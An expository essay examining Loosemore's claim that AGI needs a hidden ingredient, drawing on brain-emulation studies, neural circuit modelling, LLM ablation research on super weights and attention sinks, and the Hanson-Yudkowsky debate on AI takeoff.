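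It's also unclear what the builder should copy. Loosemore said in 2011 that he starts from an overwhelming amount of cognitive psychology and tries to make sense of it in terms of mechanisms. Most of the evidence in cognitive psychology concerns behaviour, such as how fast people respond, what they forget and which mistakes they make. A builder who relies on it therefore has to infer mechanisms from behaviour, and Loosemore's argument is that this inference is unreliable. Generators reduce the problem because the builder tries many mechanisms instead of deducing one. But if every generator leaves out the hidden ingredient, changing the parameters won't add it.

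*Complexity and incremental AGI design* (2007) and *Reducing AGI complexity* both advise builders to copy the brain's high-level patterns but design simpler low-level mechanisms of their own. Loosemore also draws mainly on high-level observations, so he needs a further reason to think his low-level mechanisms are closer to the brain's than those of builders who follow this advice.

John Rose objected on the AGI list that a monkey brain is already close to a human one, and he also asked whether a simulation could get any closer. It probably couldn't in biological detail. A monkey has real neurons, the same chemical messengers as a person and nearly the same major brain parts, yet it can't learn algebra. A large language model can solve algebra problems easily, though it is far less like a human brain. Overall resemblance is therefore a poor guide to intellectual ability, and a useful measure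 of closeness would have to weight some differences more than others. To set those weights, researchers would have to find out which mechanisms matter, and the remedy was supposed to make that unnecessary.

No two people have the same brain, and even identical twins differ in many of the connections between their brain cells. Nearly all of these brains produce general intelligence, so a design can vary in those ways without losing it. A builder could treat the range of healthy human variation as a rough minimum for how much error a copy can tolerate. But this range doesn't show how much error is tolerable in features that all healthy people share, and a mechanism that every brain needs would be one of those features.

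Artificial ears are a more hopeful precedent. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that only a tiny fraction of the ways a signal-processing organ's physical state can vary are key to its function, and that reproducing those few accurately enough reproduces the function. A cochlear implant replaces thousands of sensory cells with about twenty electrodes, and many users can follow a conversation, though most of them find music much harder. Whether the copy is close enough therefore depends on what it is for. Engineers also knew in advance what an ear should send to the brain, but nobody has a comparable specification for most of the brain itself.

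*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* also gives a reason for pessimism about working out the brain's low-level details. The brain might do a particular thing elegantly, or it might do it in a bizarre way that researchers could understand only by, say, measuring mechanical stress on cell membranes or simulating 492 components that can't be simplified. If the brain's methods are often this bizarre, a builder can either copy the details without understanding them or find another mechanism that does the same job.

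### Scale separation

Loosemore and his critics did not cite evidence from attempts to model nervous systems in these exchanges, although some already existed. Such evidence is directly relevant to how much a copy can leave out.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a study of what it would take to copy a particular brain into software. Their plan requires a detailed scan of the brain's structure and knowledge of the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. A computer would use these to simulate the brain, so no one would need to understand intelligence.

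The global-local disconnect does not prevent someone from copying the mind or brain. Someone who copies the rules of Conway's Game of Life exactly will get gliders without knowing that gliders exist. But the copyist has to choose a level of detail at which to stop, since nobody can track every atom in a brain.

A system has *scale separation* if the details below some level can be ignored or averaged without changing what happens above it. An ordinary computer has it by design. For example, a program that reproduces the logic of an old games console will run the console's games without simulating the electrons in the original chip. Thompson's evolved circuit lacked scale separation at the level of logic because some of its cells affected the output only through physical side effects.

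Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels for an emulation, from large modules of the mind down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at a workshop in 2007, most participants expected the right level to lie somewhere among three in the middle:

| What the emulation represents | Estimated operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Individual neurons that send pulses through connections | 10^18 |
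| The electrical state of many small compartments within each neuron | 10^22 |
| The concentrations of chemicals in those compartments as well | 10^25 |

Opinions on the computing power required differ by a factor of ten million. Two participants thought an emulation might need still finer detail, about the states of protein complexes, at least until researchers understood the basics. Two others were more optimistic about simpler models.

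Loosemore's remedy lacks a measure of how close a copy must be, and scale separation is the nearest thing to one in this literature. If scale separation holds at the level of individual neurons, a copy that is faithful to that level is close enough, however much chemistry it leaves out. But Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that scale separation exists at a convenient level, and a poll of experts can't establish that it does. Modellers have to test it on brains small enough to copy.

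### The roundworm and the fruit fly

The adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. Forty years later, no computer model reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes finding food, mating, avoiding harm and learning from experience.

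One reason is that a wiring map shows which cells touch and roughly how large the contacts are, but not how strongly one cell affects another, or even whether it excites or inhibits that cell. The map also misses signals that don't travel through the wiring.

Francesco Randi and colleagues measured the effect of these omissions in 2023. They activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light while recording activity in the others, which gave results for 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. The team repeated the measurements in mutant worms and found that part of the difference came from molecules that neurons release outside their synapses (the contacts where they normally exchange signals). These molecules can reach cells that have no direct connection to the sender.

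A modeller who had only the map would have left out this signalling, much as an engineer would have left out Thompson's disconnected cells. But it is a weaker example of a hidden ingredient, because biologists had known for decades that neurons release such molecules. The hard part was finding out which cells respond to them and how much.

Modellers can fill some gaps by fitting a model to data. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half of the total, including the electrical behaviour of each in some detail. They connected this model to a simulated body in simulated fluid. It took a good deal of training to adjust the strengths of the connections until activity in different neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings from living worms. The simulated worm then moved towards food along a zigzag path, as real ones do. This suggests that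 tuning can make an incomplete copy good enough for a particular purpose, in this case reproducing one behaviour, but it doesn't show that the same copy would learn or mate.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the wiring from a newly completed map. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical messenger each neuron uses, so the modellers could guess whether it excites or inhibits its targets.

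Everything else in the model was very simple. Each neuron was a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit. In such a unit, incoming pulses push the voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. All the neurons had the same electrical properties, whatever their shape. The modellers had only one number to tune for the whole brain, the strength given to every synapse. They left out hormones, the animal's internal state and direct electrical connections between cells.

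Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons and recorded which others became active. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that the flies need to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the feeding motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this by activating those neurons with light in living flies. The model also identified a small circuit that makes flies groom their antennae.

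So a partial emulation can leave out nearly all the detail inside its neurons and still give correct answers. This is good evidence for scale separation in some circuits, and evidence against the idea that biological systems generally stop working when simplified. But the fly model simplifies the neurons while keeping the fly's own wiring, including millions of connections whose purpose nobody knows, so it isn't a tidied-up copy in Loosemore's sense. Predicting which neurons respond to a taste of sugar is also much easier than producing a fly's behaviour over a day.

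In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that employs Shiu, connected a version of the model to a simulated body and released a video in which the fly walks, grooms itself and feeds. Some viewers called it an uploaded fly, but the 2024 paper doesn't support that. Its model contains the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, so the legs needed movement controllers that didn't come from the brain map. The model's connections also have fixed strengths, so it can't learn.

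Larger models have not yet done more. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped every connection in that cortex, so the model's wiring could follow only general patterns found in mice. The simulation was a computing achievement, but it did not recreate a mouse's mind. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and finds that emulating small brains is now limited mainly by a lack of data rather than computing power.

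Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar asked in 2025 how much of this data a copy needs. They created an artificial "teacher" network that performed a task, and gave a "student" network the same wiring but different properties for its individual neurons, since a wiring map doesn't reveal these. Even after they trained the student to perform the same task, its internal activity often differed from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually matched the teacher's too.

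This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a brain, because a modest number of the right measurements can make up for ignorance about all the other cells. It may be even more encouraging for someone who only wants intelligence, because the student could do the task without working like the teacher inside. A copy can therefore perform the task without being close enough to count as the same mind. However, the networks were artificial, and the student and teacher obeyed equations of the same form. Modellers lack that advantage if their equations leave out a whole kind of signal, as early models of the worm did.

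### Many settings for one rhythm

The most direct evidence about how exact a neural mechanism must be comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A small group of neurons there, called the pyloric network, produces a steady rhythm that moves the muscles at the rear of the stomach. The network has three sets of neurons that fire in a fixed order, and physiologists know its wiring well.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder wanted to know how precisely the properties of such a circuit have to be set. In 2004 they reported on simulations with three model cells, one for each set of neurons. They used five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third. The versions differed in the strengths of the electrical currents through their membranes. Seven synapses connected the cells, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations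 of cells and synapses.

About 4 million of the circuits, a fifth of the total, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared these with recordings from living lobsters on fifteen features, such as burst length and the time between bursts, and 452,516 circuits fell within the natural range on all fifteen. Some of these had nearly indistinguishable rhythms even though their cells and synapses were set very differently.

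This counts against the idea that a working neural circuit depends on one special combination of settings. If intelligence is like the pyloric rhythm, a copy doesn't need the exact settings of any human brain, and trial and error may quickly find settings that work. A random choice from the 20 million would succeed about once in 45 attempts.

Real animals vary in a similar way. David Schulz and colleagues found in 2006 that the strength of a given current in the same identified neuron can differ two- to fourfold from one crab to another, though all the crabs have working stomachs.

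But Prinz and colleagues varied only amounts. Every circuit used the same set of currents and the same plan of connections, which physiologists had worked out over decades. The study therefore offers little evidence about what happens when a builder leaves out a kind of mechanism. Loosemore had a similar problem in mind when he warned Edward Porter that if a project starts by attaching a truth value to every fact, adjusting its parameters may never lead to complete intelligence. Producing the rhythm is also a much simpler task than thinking, and nobody knows whether a smaller share of settings works for harder tasks.

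Circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions may also behave differently under stress. Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the pyloric networks of crabs and found in 2012 that the rhythm stayed orderly up to about 23°C but broke down above that, in different ways in different animals. Someone who tested two of these networks only at lower temperatures would have thought them equivalent. Tests of a partial emulation of a mind would have the same limitation, because a copy could match people on every laboratory task and still fail under untested conditions.

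### When the average of working neurons doesn't work

Modellers often measure each property in several animals and use the averages, because they can seldom measure everything in a single cell before it dies. This may seem safe if many different settings work. Jorge Golowasch, Mark Goldman, Larry Abbott and Eve Marder tested the practice in their 2002 paper *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*.

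Researchers used a model of one neuron with five currents and randomly varied the maximum strength of each current. They selected the model neurons whose voltage rose slowly and produced a single spike at its peak, then built a new neuron using the group's average strength for each current. The new neuron fired three spikes at each peak, even though every neuron in the group fired only one.

Averaging the settings of working neurons can fail because of the shape of the region those settings occupy. Suppose, as a much simpler case, that a neuron works only if two of its settings multiply to 4. Settings of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but their average is 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25. The working combinations lie along a curve, and the average of points on a curve usually falls off it. Similarly, the one-spike neurons occupied a bent region in the five-dimensional space of settings,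 and their average lay outside that region.

This supports Loosemore's worry about assembly without any mysterious ingredient. A team could measure every part of a brain correctly, leave nothing out, and still build something that behaves wrongly, because the measurements come from different individuals whose parts were balanced differently. Checking each part would reveal no error, since every value would be typical of healthy animals. A theory of the mind built from the average results of many psychological experiments could go wrong in the same way, and most of the evidence Loosemore wanted to start from is available to builders only as such averages.

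The failure was mild, though. The averaged neuron still fired in regular bursts, with two spikes too many, and a modeller who knew the target could see the error at once and adjust the currents together until it disappeared. A mind made of many such neurons might magnify the errors or cancel them out, and we can't tell which from simulating a single cell.

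## Small parts that trained networks depend on

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test than neurons do. Researchers can disable any part of a trained network and measure how much worse it performs, a procedure they call *ablation*. They can also train a second network without that part and see whether it performs as well.

### A search that follows a slope

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which start at random values. During training, the model receives text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, meaning a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how badly it did:

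loss = −ln P(actual next token | all earlier tokens)

In gradient descent, the training program calculates for every weight at once whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new text. No designer assigns a meaning to any weight, and when training ends nobody knows what most of them do.

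The success of this method can be read as support for Loosemore's argument, because capable language models came from search and experiment, not from a theory of intelligence.

The evidence can also be read as counting against Loosemore. He expected a search for the missing mechanisms to be infeasible unless it started close to the human design. But companies can complete these searches in weeks or months, and the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is not a model of human cognition.

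The search is feasible because gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight. Testing each weight separately in a model with seven billion weights would take seven billion tests for a single step. Gradient descent gets all seven billion slopes with about as much computation as three tests. It can do this because designers build networks from operations whose output changes gradually as the weights change. In terms of Loosemore's map from designs to behaviour, they chose a region where the map is smooth.

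A defender of Loosemore could point out that text written by people guided the search. But that text is a record of behaviour, and Loosemore argued that designers can't work back from behaviour to mechanism. Gradient descent finds mechanisms that produce the behaviour without anyone having to understand them. So Loosemore was right that people would not derive these mechanisms, but he greatly overestimated how hard it would be to search for them, at least for the abilities that language models have.

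### One weight in seven billion

A search that nobody supervises in detail can produce strange parts, and some of the strangest are in transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the *hidden state*, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so what an early block adds stays there until a later block cancels it.

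In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the model Llama-7B to zero and measured accuracy on seven standard tests and *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
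|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Without the super weight, the model writes gibberish. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. The damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9 per cent.

The super weight is in a feed-forward block near the start of the network. It multiplies an unusually large input, producing an enormous value in one position of the hidden state. This value persists through the remaining layers. Removing the weight shrinks the value by 75 per cent. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value by hand, the model recovered about 42 per cent of the accuracy it had lost, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

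This is close to Loosemore's hidden ingredient. A copy missing just one of seven billion weights could lose almost all its ability, much as Thompson's circuit failed without one cell that seemed to be connected to nothing. The super weight can't be identified by size alone either, since some of the 7,000 harmless weights were larger. But Yu and colleagues found it easily by running a model once, on one prompt, and looking for where an abnormally large input and an abnormally large output coincided. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

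Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. They saw no effect in five others, but they had chosen the weights in those models by size alone, so they may have missed the important ones.

They also tried to improve two models by training only their 100 to 8,192 largest weights. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell to about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of block raised the smaller model's accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent. Most of the weights in the failed experiment were probably not super weights, since Yu and colleagues had found only two in one of these models and four in the other. Still, the result suggests that trying to repair a system by adjusting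 only the parts that look most important may make it worse.

Other ablations have produced similar collapses. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three neurons out of more than a billion destroyed a model with 72 billion weights, and that such failures are sudden. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which a model tolerated the removal of whole layers but collapsed when the cuts reached its early and middle layers, and further training could not repair it.

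These results come from removing parts of finished networks, so they may support Goertzel and Wigmore's expectation that a mind with a few parts missing would achieve almost nothing less than they seem to. A network's average loss mostly falls gradually during training, so a sudden collapse when a part is removed is poor evidence that the lost ability arrived suddenly. The rest of the network can come to rely on a part long after that part first appears, as Muller argued of organisms.

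### A constant stored in the first word

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the enormous values that Yu and colleagues traced to super weights. An *activation* is a number that the network computes while it processes a text, whereas a weight is fixed once training ends. For a short sentence, the hidden states at one layer of LLaMA2-7B contain about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 10,000 times the typical size. The massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

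Setting these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear cut the model's average accuracy from 69.0 to 36.8 per cent. Replacing them with their average values over 100 texts did not reduce accuracy, so they carry almost no information about the text. The model relies on a constant, which it learned to store in tokens whose meaning matters little.

The constant has its effect in the attention blocks. Before each block, the transformer rescales the hidden state to a standard overall size. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one of them 2,000 and the rest about 0.2. After rescaling, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.006, so little that is specific to the token remains. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the rescaled states of such tokens are almost identical, whatever the original words were. In the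 seven models tested, over 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Later layers therefore receive one token that looks nearly the same whatever the text.

They need such a token because of how attention works. An attention block contains many *heads*, and each head gives every token it can see a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of the head's attention:

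share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The shares always add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. Suppose a head responds only to apostrophes and receives five tokens, none of them an apostrophe. If the first token scores 6 and the others score 0, the first gets 99 per cent of the attention and the others get about a quarter of one per cent each. As long as the first token contributes little to the output, the head is effectively switched off. Researchers call a token that absorbs spare attention an *attention sink*.

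Suppose an attention head gives 99 per cent of its attention to the first token and 0.25 per cent to each of four others. If someone deletes the first token, each of the others gets 25 per cent, and the head adds irrelevant material to the hidden state. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran into this problem when they tried to save memory in long conversations by discarding the oldest tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

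The damage varied greatly between models. In a second test, discarding the first tokens raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 9.59 to 3,360, but that of Falcon-7B only from 12.1 to 17.9. Both are transformers of about the same size, trained to predict text, so even similar systems can differ widely in how much they depend on a part.

### An off switch for attention

If heads use the first token to switch themselves off, a proper off switch should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested one. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the hidden state x of the current token:

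gated output = head output × σ(xW)

W is extra weights that the model learns, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

Qiu and colleagues compared models with 15 billion weights, each trained on 400 billion tokens. In the ordinary model, the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention, averaged over the layers. In the gated model it received 4.8 per cent, and the average size of the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 94. The gated model also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 5.76 against 6.03. A simpler version with one gate per head achieved 5.79 and added only 1.6 million weights. Extra size can't explain the improvement, because adding more heads, with about 200 million weights, only lowered perplexity to 5.95.

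The gate also made training more robust. In one comparison of smaller models, when Qiu and colleagues increased the size of the training steps, the ordinary model failed to learn, while the gated model did slightly better than it had with smaller steps. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the work one of its best paper awards for 2025. According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen3-Next model released in September 2025 already used the gate.

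Researchers found a part that looked bizarre and was indispensable, worked out what it did, and replaced it with a tidier part that worked better. Loosemore thought a builder could not do this. It is a single case, and the researchers had open access to a working system, but it shows that an ingredient can be impossible to guess beforehand and still be easy to understand once found.

Later experiments separated the massive activations from the sinks. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models with seven billion weights from scratch, changing one feature at a time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads that direct much of their attention to the first token.

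| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Rescaling replaced by a function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate that depends on the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions with a long context | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

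Perplexity hardly changes from row to row, although sinks and massive activations appear in some rows and not in others. A gate with a fixed setting doesn't remove the sinks, presumably because a head has to switch off in some contexts and not in others. The gated model did as well as the standard models with hardly any sinks, so sinks are not necessarily a sign of quality, even though the better-trained standard models tended to have more of them.

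Researchers disagree about whether models should have sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks always made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. This is compatible with the gating results if the models had no other way to switch a head off. Researchers also disagree about where massive activations come from. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes them more to the training procedure than to the architecture, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that their causal link with sinks differs between architectures.

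Massive activations can be a poor solution even when a network depends on them, because they can also make its calculations fail. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that this happened in Google's Gemma-3 models, where they grew too large for a common 16-bit number format that can't hold values much above 65,500.

### A proof that sinks are necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable for one task. The model reads a fixed start token followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. It must output zero everywhere else.

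A single-layer model that solves this task almost perfectly must form a sink, putting nearly all its attention on the start token whenever there is no trigger. Without a sink, a fair share of its attention at ordinary positions would fall on tokens with content. Since the output there has to be zero, the model would have to turn that content into almost nothing before adding it up. But it processes content the same way at every position, so it would also have almost nothing to average at the trigger. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position.

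The proof depends on softmax, or at least on some rule that keeps a head's total attention from falling close to zero. Ran-Milo shows that a model can solve the same task perfectly without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't force the shares to add up to one. So even a mathematical proof that a part is indispensable may hold only while the rest of the design stays fixed.

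### Residual connections

A massive activation can persist through a transformer because of residual connections. These connections are also a strong example of a small change that made a class of deep learning designs work.

Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep network often made it perform worse, though researchers expected it to improve. In December 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published a comparison of image classifiers with 20 and 56 layers. The deeper network made more errors even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting wasn't the cause.

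This was puzzling because the deeper network could in principle do everything the shallower one did. Its first 20 layers could copy the shallower network, and the other 36 could pass their input on unchanged. So there were weights that would have made the deeper network perform at least as well, but gradient descent did not find them.

He and colleagues changed what each small group of layers had to learn. Instead of producing a new output from its input x, the group produces a correction F(x), and the network adds the two:

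output = x + F(x)

A group can now pass its input on unchanged by learning F(x) = 0, which is easy. With these connections, the 56-layer network made errors on 7.0 per cent of new images, against 8.8 per cent for the 20-layer one. The addition needs no extra weights.

David Balduzzi and colleagues suggested in 2017 why residual connections matter so much. In a deep network without them, the slopes for two nearly identical inputs can be almost unrelated, so the slope at one point is little help in choosing which way to go from the next. Residual connections greatly reduce this problem, or in Loosemore's terms, they smooth the map.

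A builder in 2014 who had everything except residual connections might well have concluded that very deep networks were not worth pursuing, which is the kind of situation Loosemore feared. But the missing part was not hidden in his sense, since Kaiming He and colleagues found it by asking what the extra layers should be able to do. Builders could also see partial success, because networks with 20 layers already worked well.

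Residual connections aren't strictly necessary either. In 2023 Bobby He and colleagues trained deep transformers without them by carefully choosing the starting weights and the attention mechanism. These models matched ordinary transformers but needed about five times as many training steps. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines a newer design that learns how to weight the outputs of earlier blocks instead of simply adding them up.

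### Changes that make little difference

Most changes to a transformer matter much less. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of proposed changes under the same conditions. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and many of those that did were minor or made the model larger or slower.

These changes usually produced a model about as good as the original, though a few made the models clearly worse. If intelligence depended on an exact balance of mechanisms, one would expect many of the changes to be disastrous. But the sample is biased, because researchers seldom publish a change that ruins their model. The results show that many workable designs lie close to the transformer, but they are weak evidence of how many unworkable designs do.

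A bolder change is to replace attention. A *state-space model* keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it as each token arrives, instead of looking back at every earlier token, so it needs much less computation to process long texts. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, trained such models and a transformer, each with eight billion weights, on the same data. The state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying exactly from the text, for example when looking up a number in a phone book included in it.

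A hybrid in which only four of 56 layers used attention beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. So attention seems to provide something that a fixed-size summary doesn't, but even a few layers of it help a lot. Developers have since adopted such hybrids. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3-Next combines gated attention with Gated DeltaNet, which also keeps a fixed-size summary. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its hybrid Kimi Linear, which has three fixed-size-summary layers for each attention layer, did better than full attention after the same training.

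All of these systems learn by gradient descent to predict text that people wrote, and nearly all use some form of residual connection. The comparisons show that several mechanisms can move information between tokens, but not that intelligence could arise from a very different kind of training.

### What an ablation can establish

An ablation can ruin a network because of what researchers put in the missing part's place, so that is the first thing to check. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero destroyed the model's performance, while setting them to their usual values did no damage. The later layers needed a constant, nonzero value from these activations. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was using them to process each text.

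The measured damage also depends on the test. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights of OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Testing the model only on the questions would have missed how badly its writing was damaged.

Removing a part without harming the network doesn't prove that the part is useless, because another part may do the same job, and the harm may appear only when both are removed. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind disabled single attention layers in a language model and found that later layers often partly compensated.

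Even a perfect ablation shows only whether one trained system relies on the removed part. The rest of that system developed around the part during training, so removing it afterwards is a much harsher test than training without it from the start. Llama-2 fails without its first tokens, but Qiu and colleagues trained models that barely use those tokens as attention sinks and predict text better. A part that one trained system needs may therefore be unnecessary for intelligence, and testing this requires training another system without it.

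Training a network without one of its parts is expensive, so researchers usually do it with smaller models and less data than the best systems use. A part that makes no difference at that scale might matter at a larger one. This method also can't test an ingredient that no existing network contains. If some human ability depends on such an ingredient, researchers would have to think of it and add it, because removing parts from today's networks wouldn't reveal it.

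## One great insight, one small last part, or many improvements

If today's networks lack an ingredient that human intelligence needs, adding it could transform them or barely improve them. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2008, mostly because they wanted to know how abruptly AGI would arrive. They often run four claims together:

- **Secret sauce.** One large insight accounts for most of general intelligence, and no amount of other progress makes up for lacking it.
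- **Missing gear.** The last part may be small, but the machine does little without it.
- **Usefulness threshold.** A system's underlying ability improves steadily but pays off only past some point, as a slowly improving boat becomes far more valuable once it can reach the next island.
- **Many small gains.** General intelligence comes from a large number of improvements, each of which helps a little.

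More than one of these can be true. Many small improvements can push a system past the point where it becomes useful, and the public will then see a sudden change even though progress in the laboratory was gradual. A secret sauce can also take effect slowly. As *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out, researchers might discover all the important facts about intelligence early but lack computers cheap enough to use them.

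Loosemore's hidden ingredient is small, like a missing gear, and hard to find, like a secret sauce. Unlike either, it could be right in front of people who then discard it as noise.

This explains why Loosemore and Yudkowsky, who both thought AI lacked something essential, gave opposite advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, so he wanted researchers to think harder about theory. Loosemore wanted them to run experiments, because he expected that no theory would help them find the missing part.

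Yudkowsky did accept that small parts can matter. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes him as saying that removing a few gears that make up 2 per cent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2 per cent. His example was children who grow up without human company and so miss the mental habits that people pass on. But he thought builders could redevelop such habits fairly quickly, so this kind of missing gear would be easy to replace.

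### How many insights are left

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about secret sauces for months in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. After they debated again live in 2011, Hanson summarised his position in *Debating Yudkowsky*.

Hanson thinks the dispute depends on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. For Yudkowsky to be right, one team would have to find an insight so powerful that an AI built on it could discover further insights faster than all the other teams combined. The AI would rebuild itself around each new insight, and within weeks it would know more than the rest of the world.

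Yudkowsky cited the results of human intelligence tests as one reason to expect great insights. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which might suggest a common mechanism. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes, such as a general resource in brain chemistry. He saw little reason to think clever people have a feature of brain architecture that others lack.

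Genetic evidence has since supported Hanson on this. Researchers have linked thousands of DNA variants to how long people stay in education, an imperfect stand-in for ability, and each variant has a tiny effect.

The same finding weakens an argument for the missing gear by Wei Dai, a computer scientist. He pointed out that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have been built very much like a typical professor's, and couldn't have contained separate improvements to many modules. He inferred that a few design tweaks might improve an AI just as much. But many tiny differences can add up in one person, even if none is important by itself. A typical professor is also already very capable, unlike a machine that does little until the missing gear is added.

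Hanson based his case for many small gains mainly on the history of innovation, where most of the value comes from small steps. He also cited Douglas Lenat, who concluded from his program Eurisko that the main obstacle in AI was a lack of knowledge rather than of architecture. Lenat's next project, CYC, had people enter that knowledge by hand. Hanson admitted that CYC still didn't learn fast, but he thought it might not know enough yet.

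Large language models have since partly supported each man's view. They needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, as Hanson would expect, but they learn from all that text through one general training method, and nobody builds in their skills one by one. In a published online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky said the breadth of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, refuted Hanson's expectations.

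### Chimpanzees and humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago. Animals with complex bodies have existed for more than 500 million years, so nearly everything distinctive about human thought arose in the last one or two per cent of that time. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but not 10 per cent of the human impact. Nobody has measured the 95 per cent, but the gap in impact is obvious. If evolution could produce that gap in a relatively short time, AI research might also produce one quickly.

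The best-known reply is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such changes while the systems are still weak, and the systems' usefulness should increase more smoothly.

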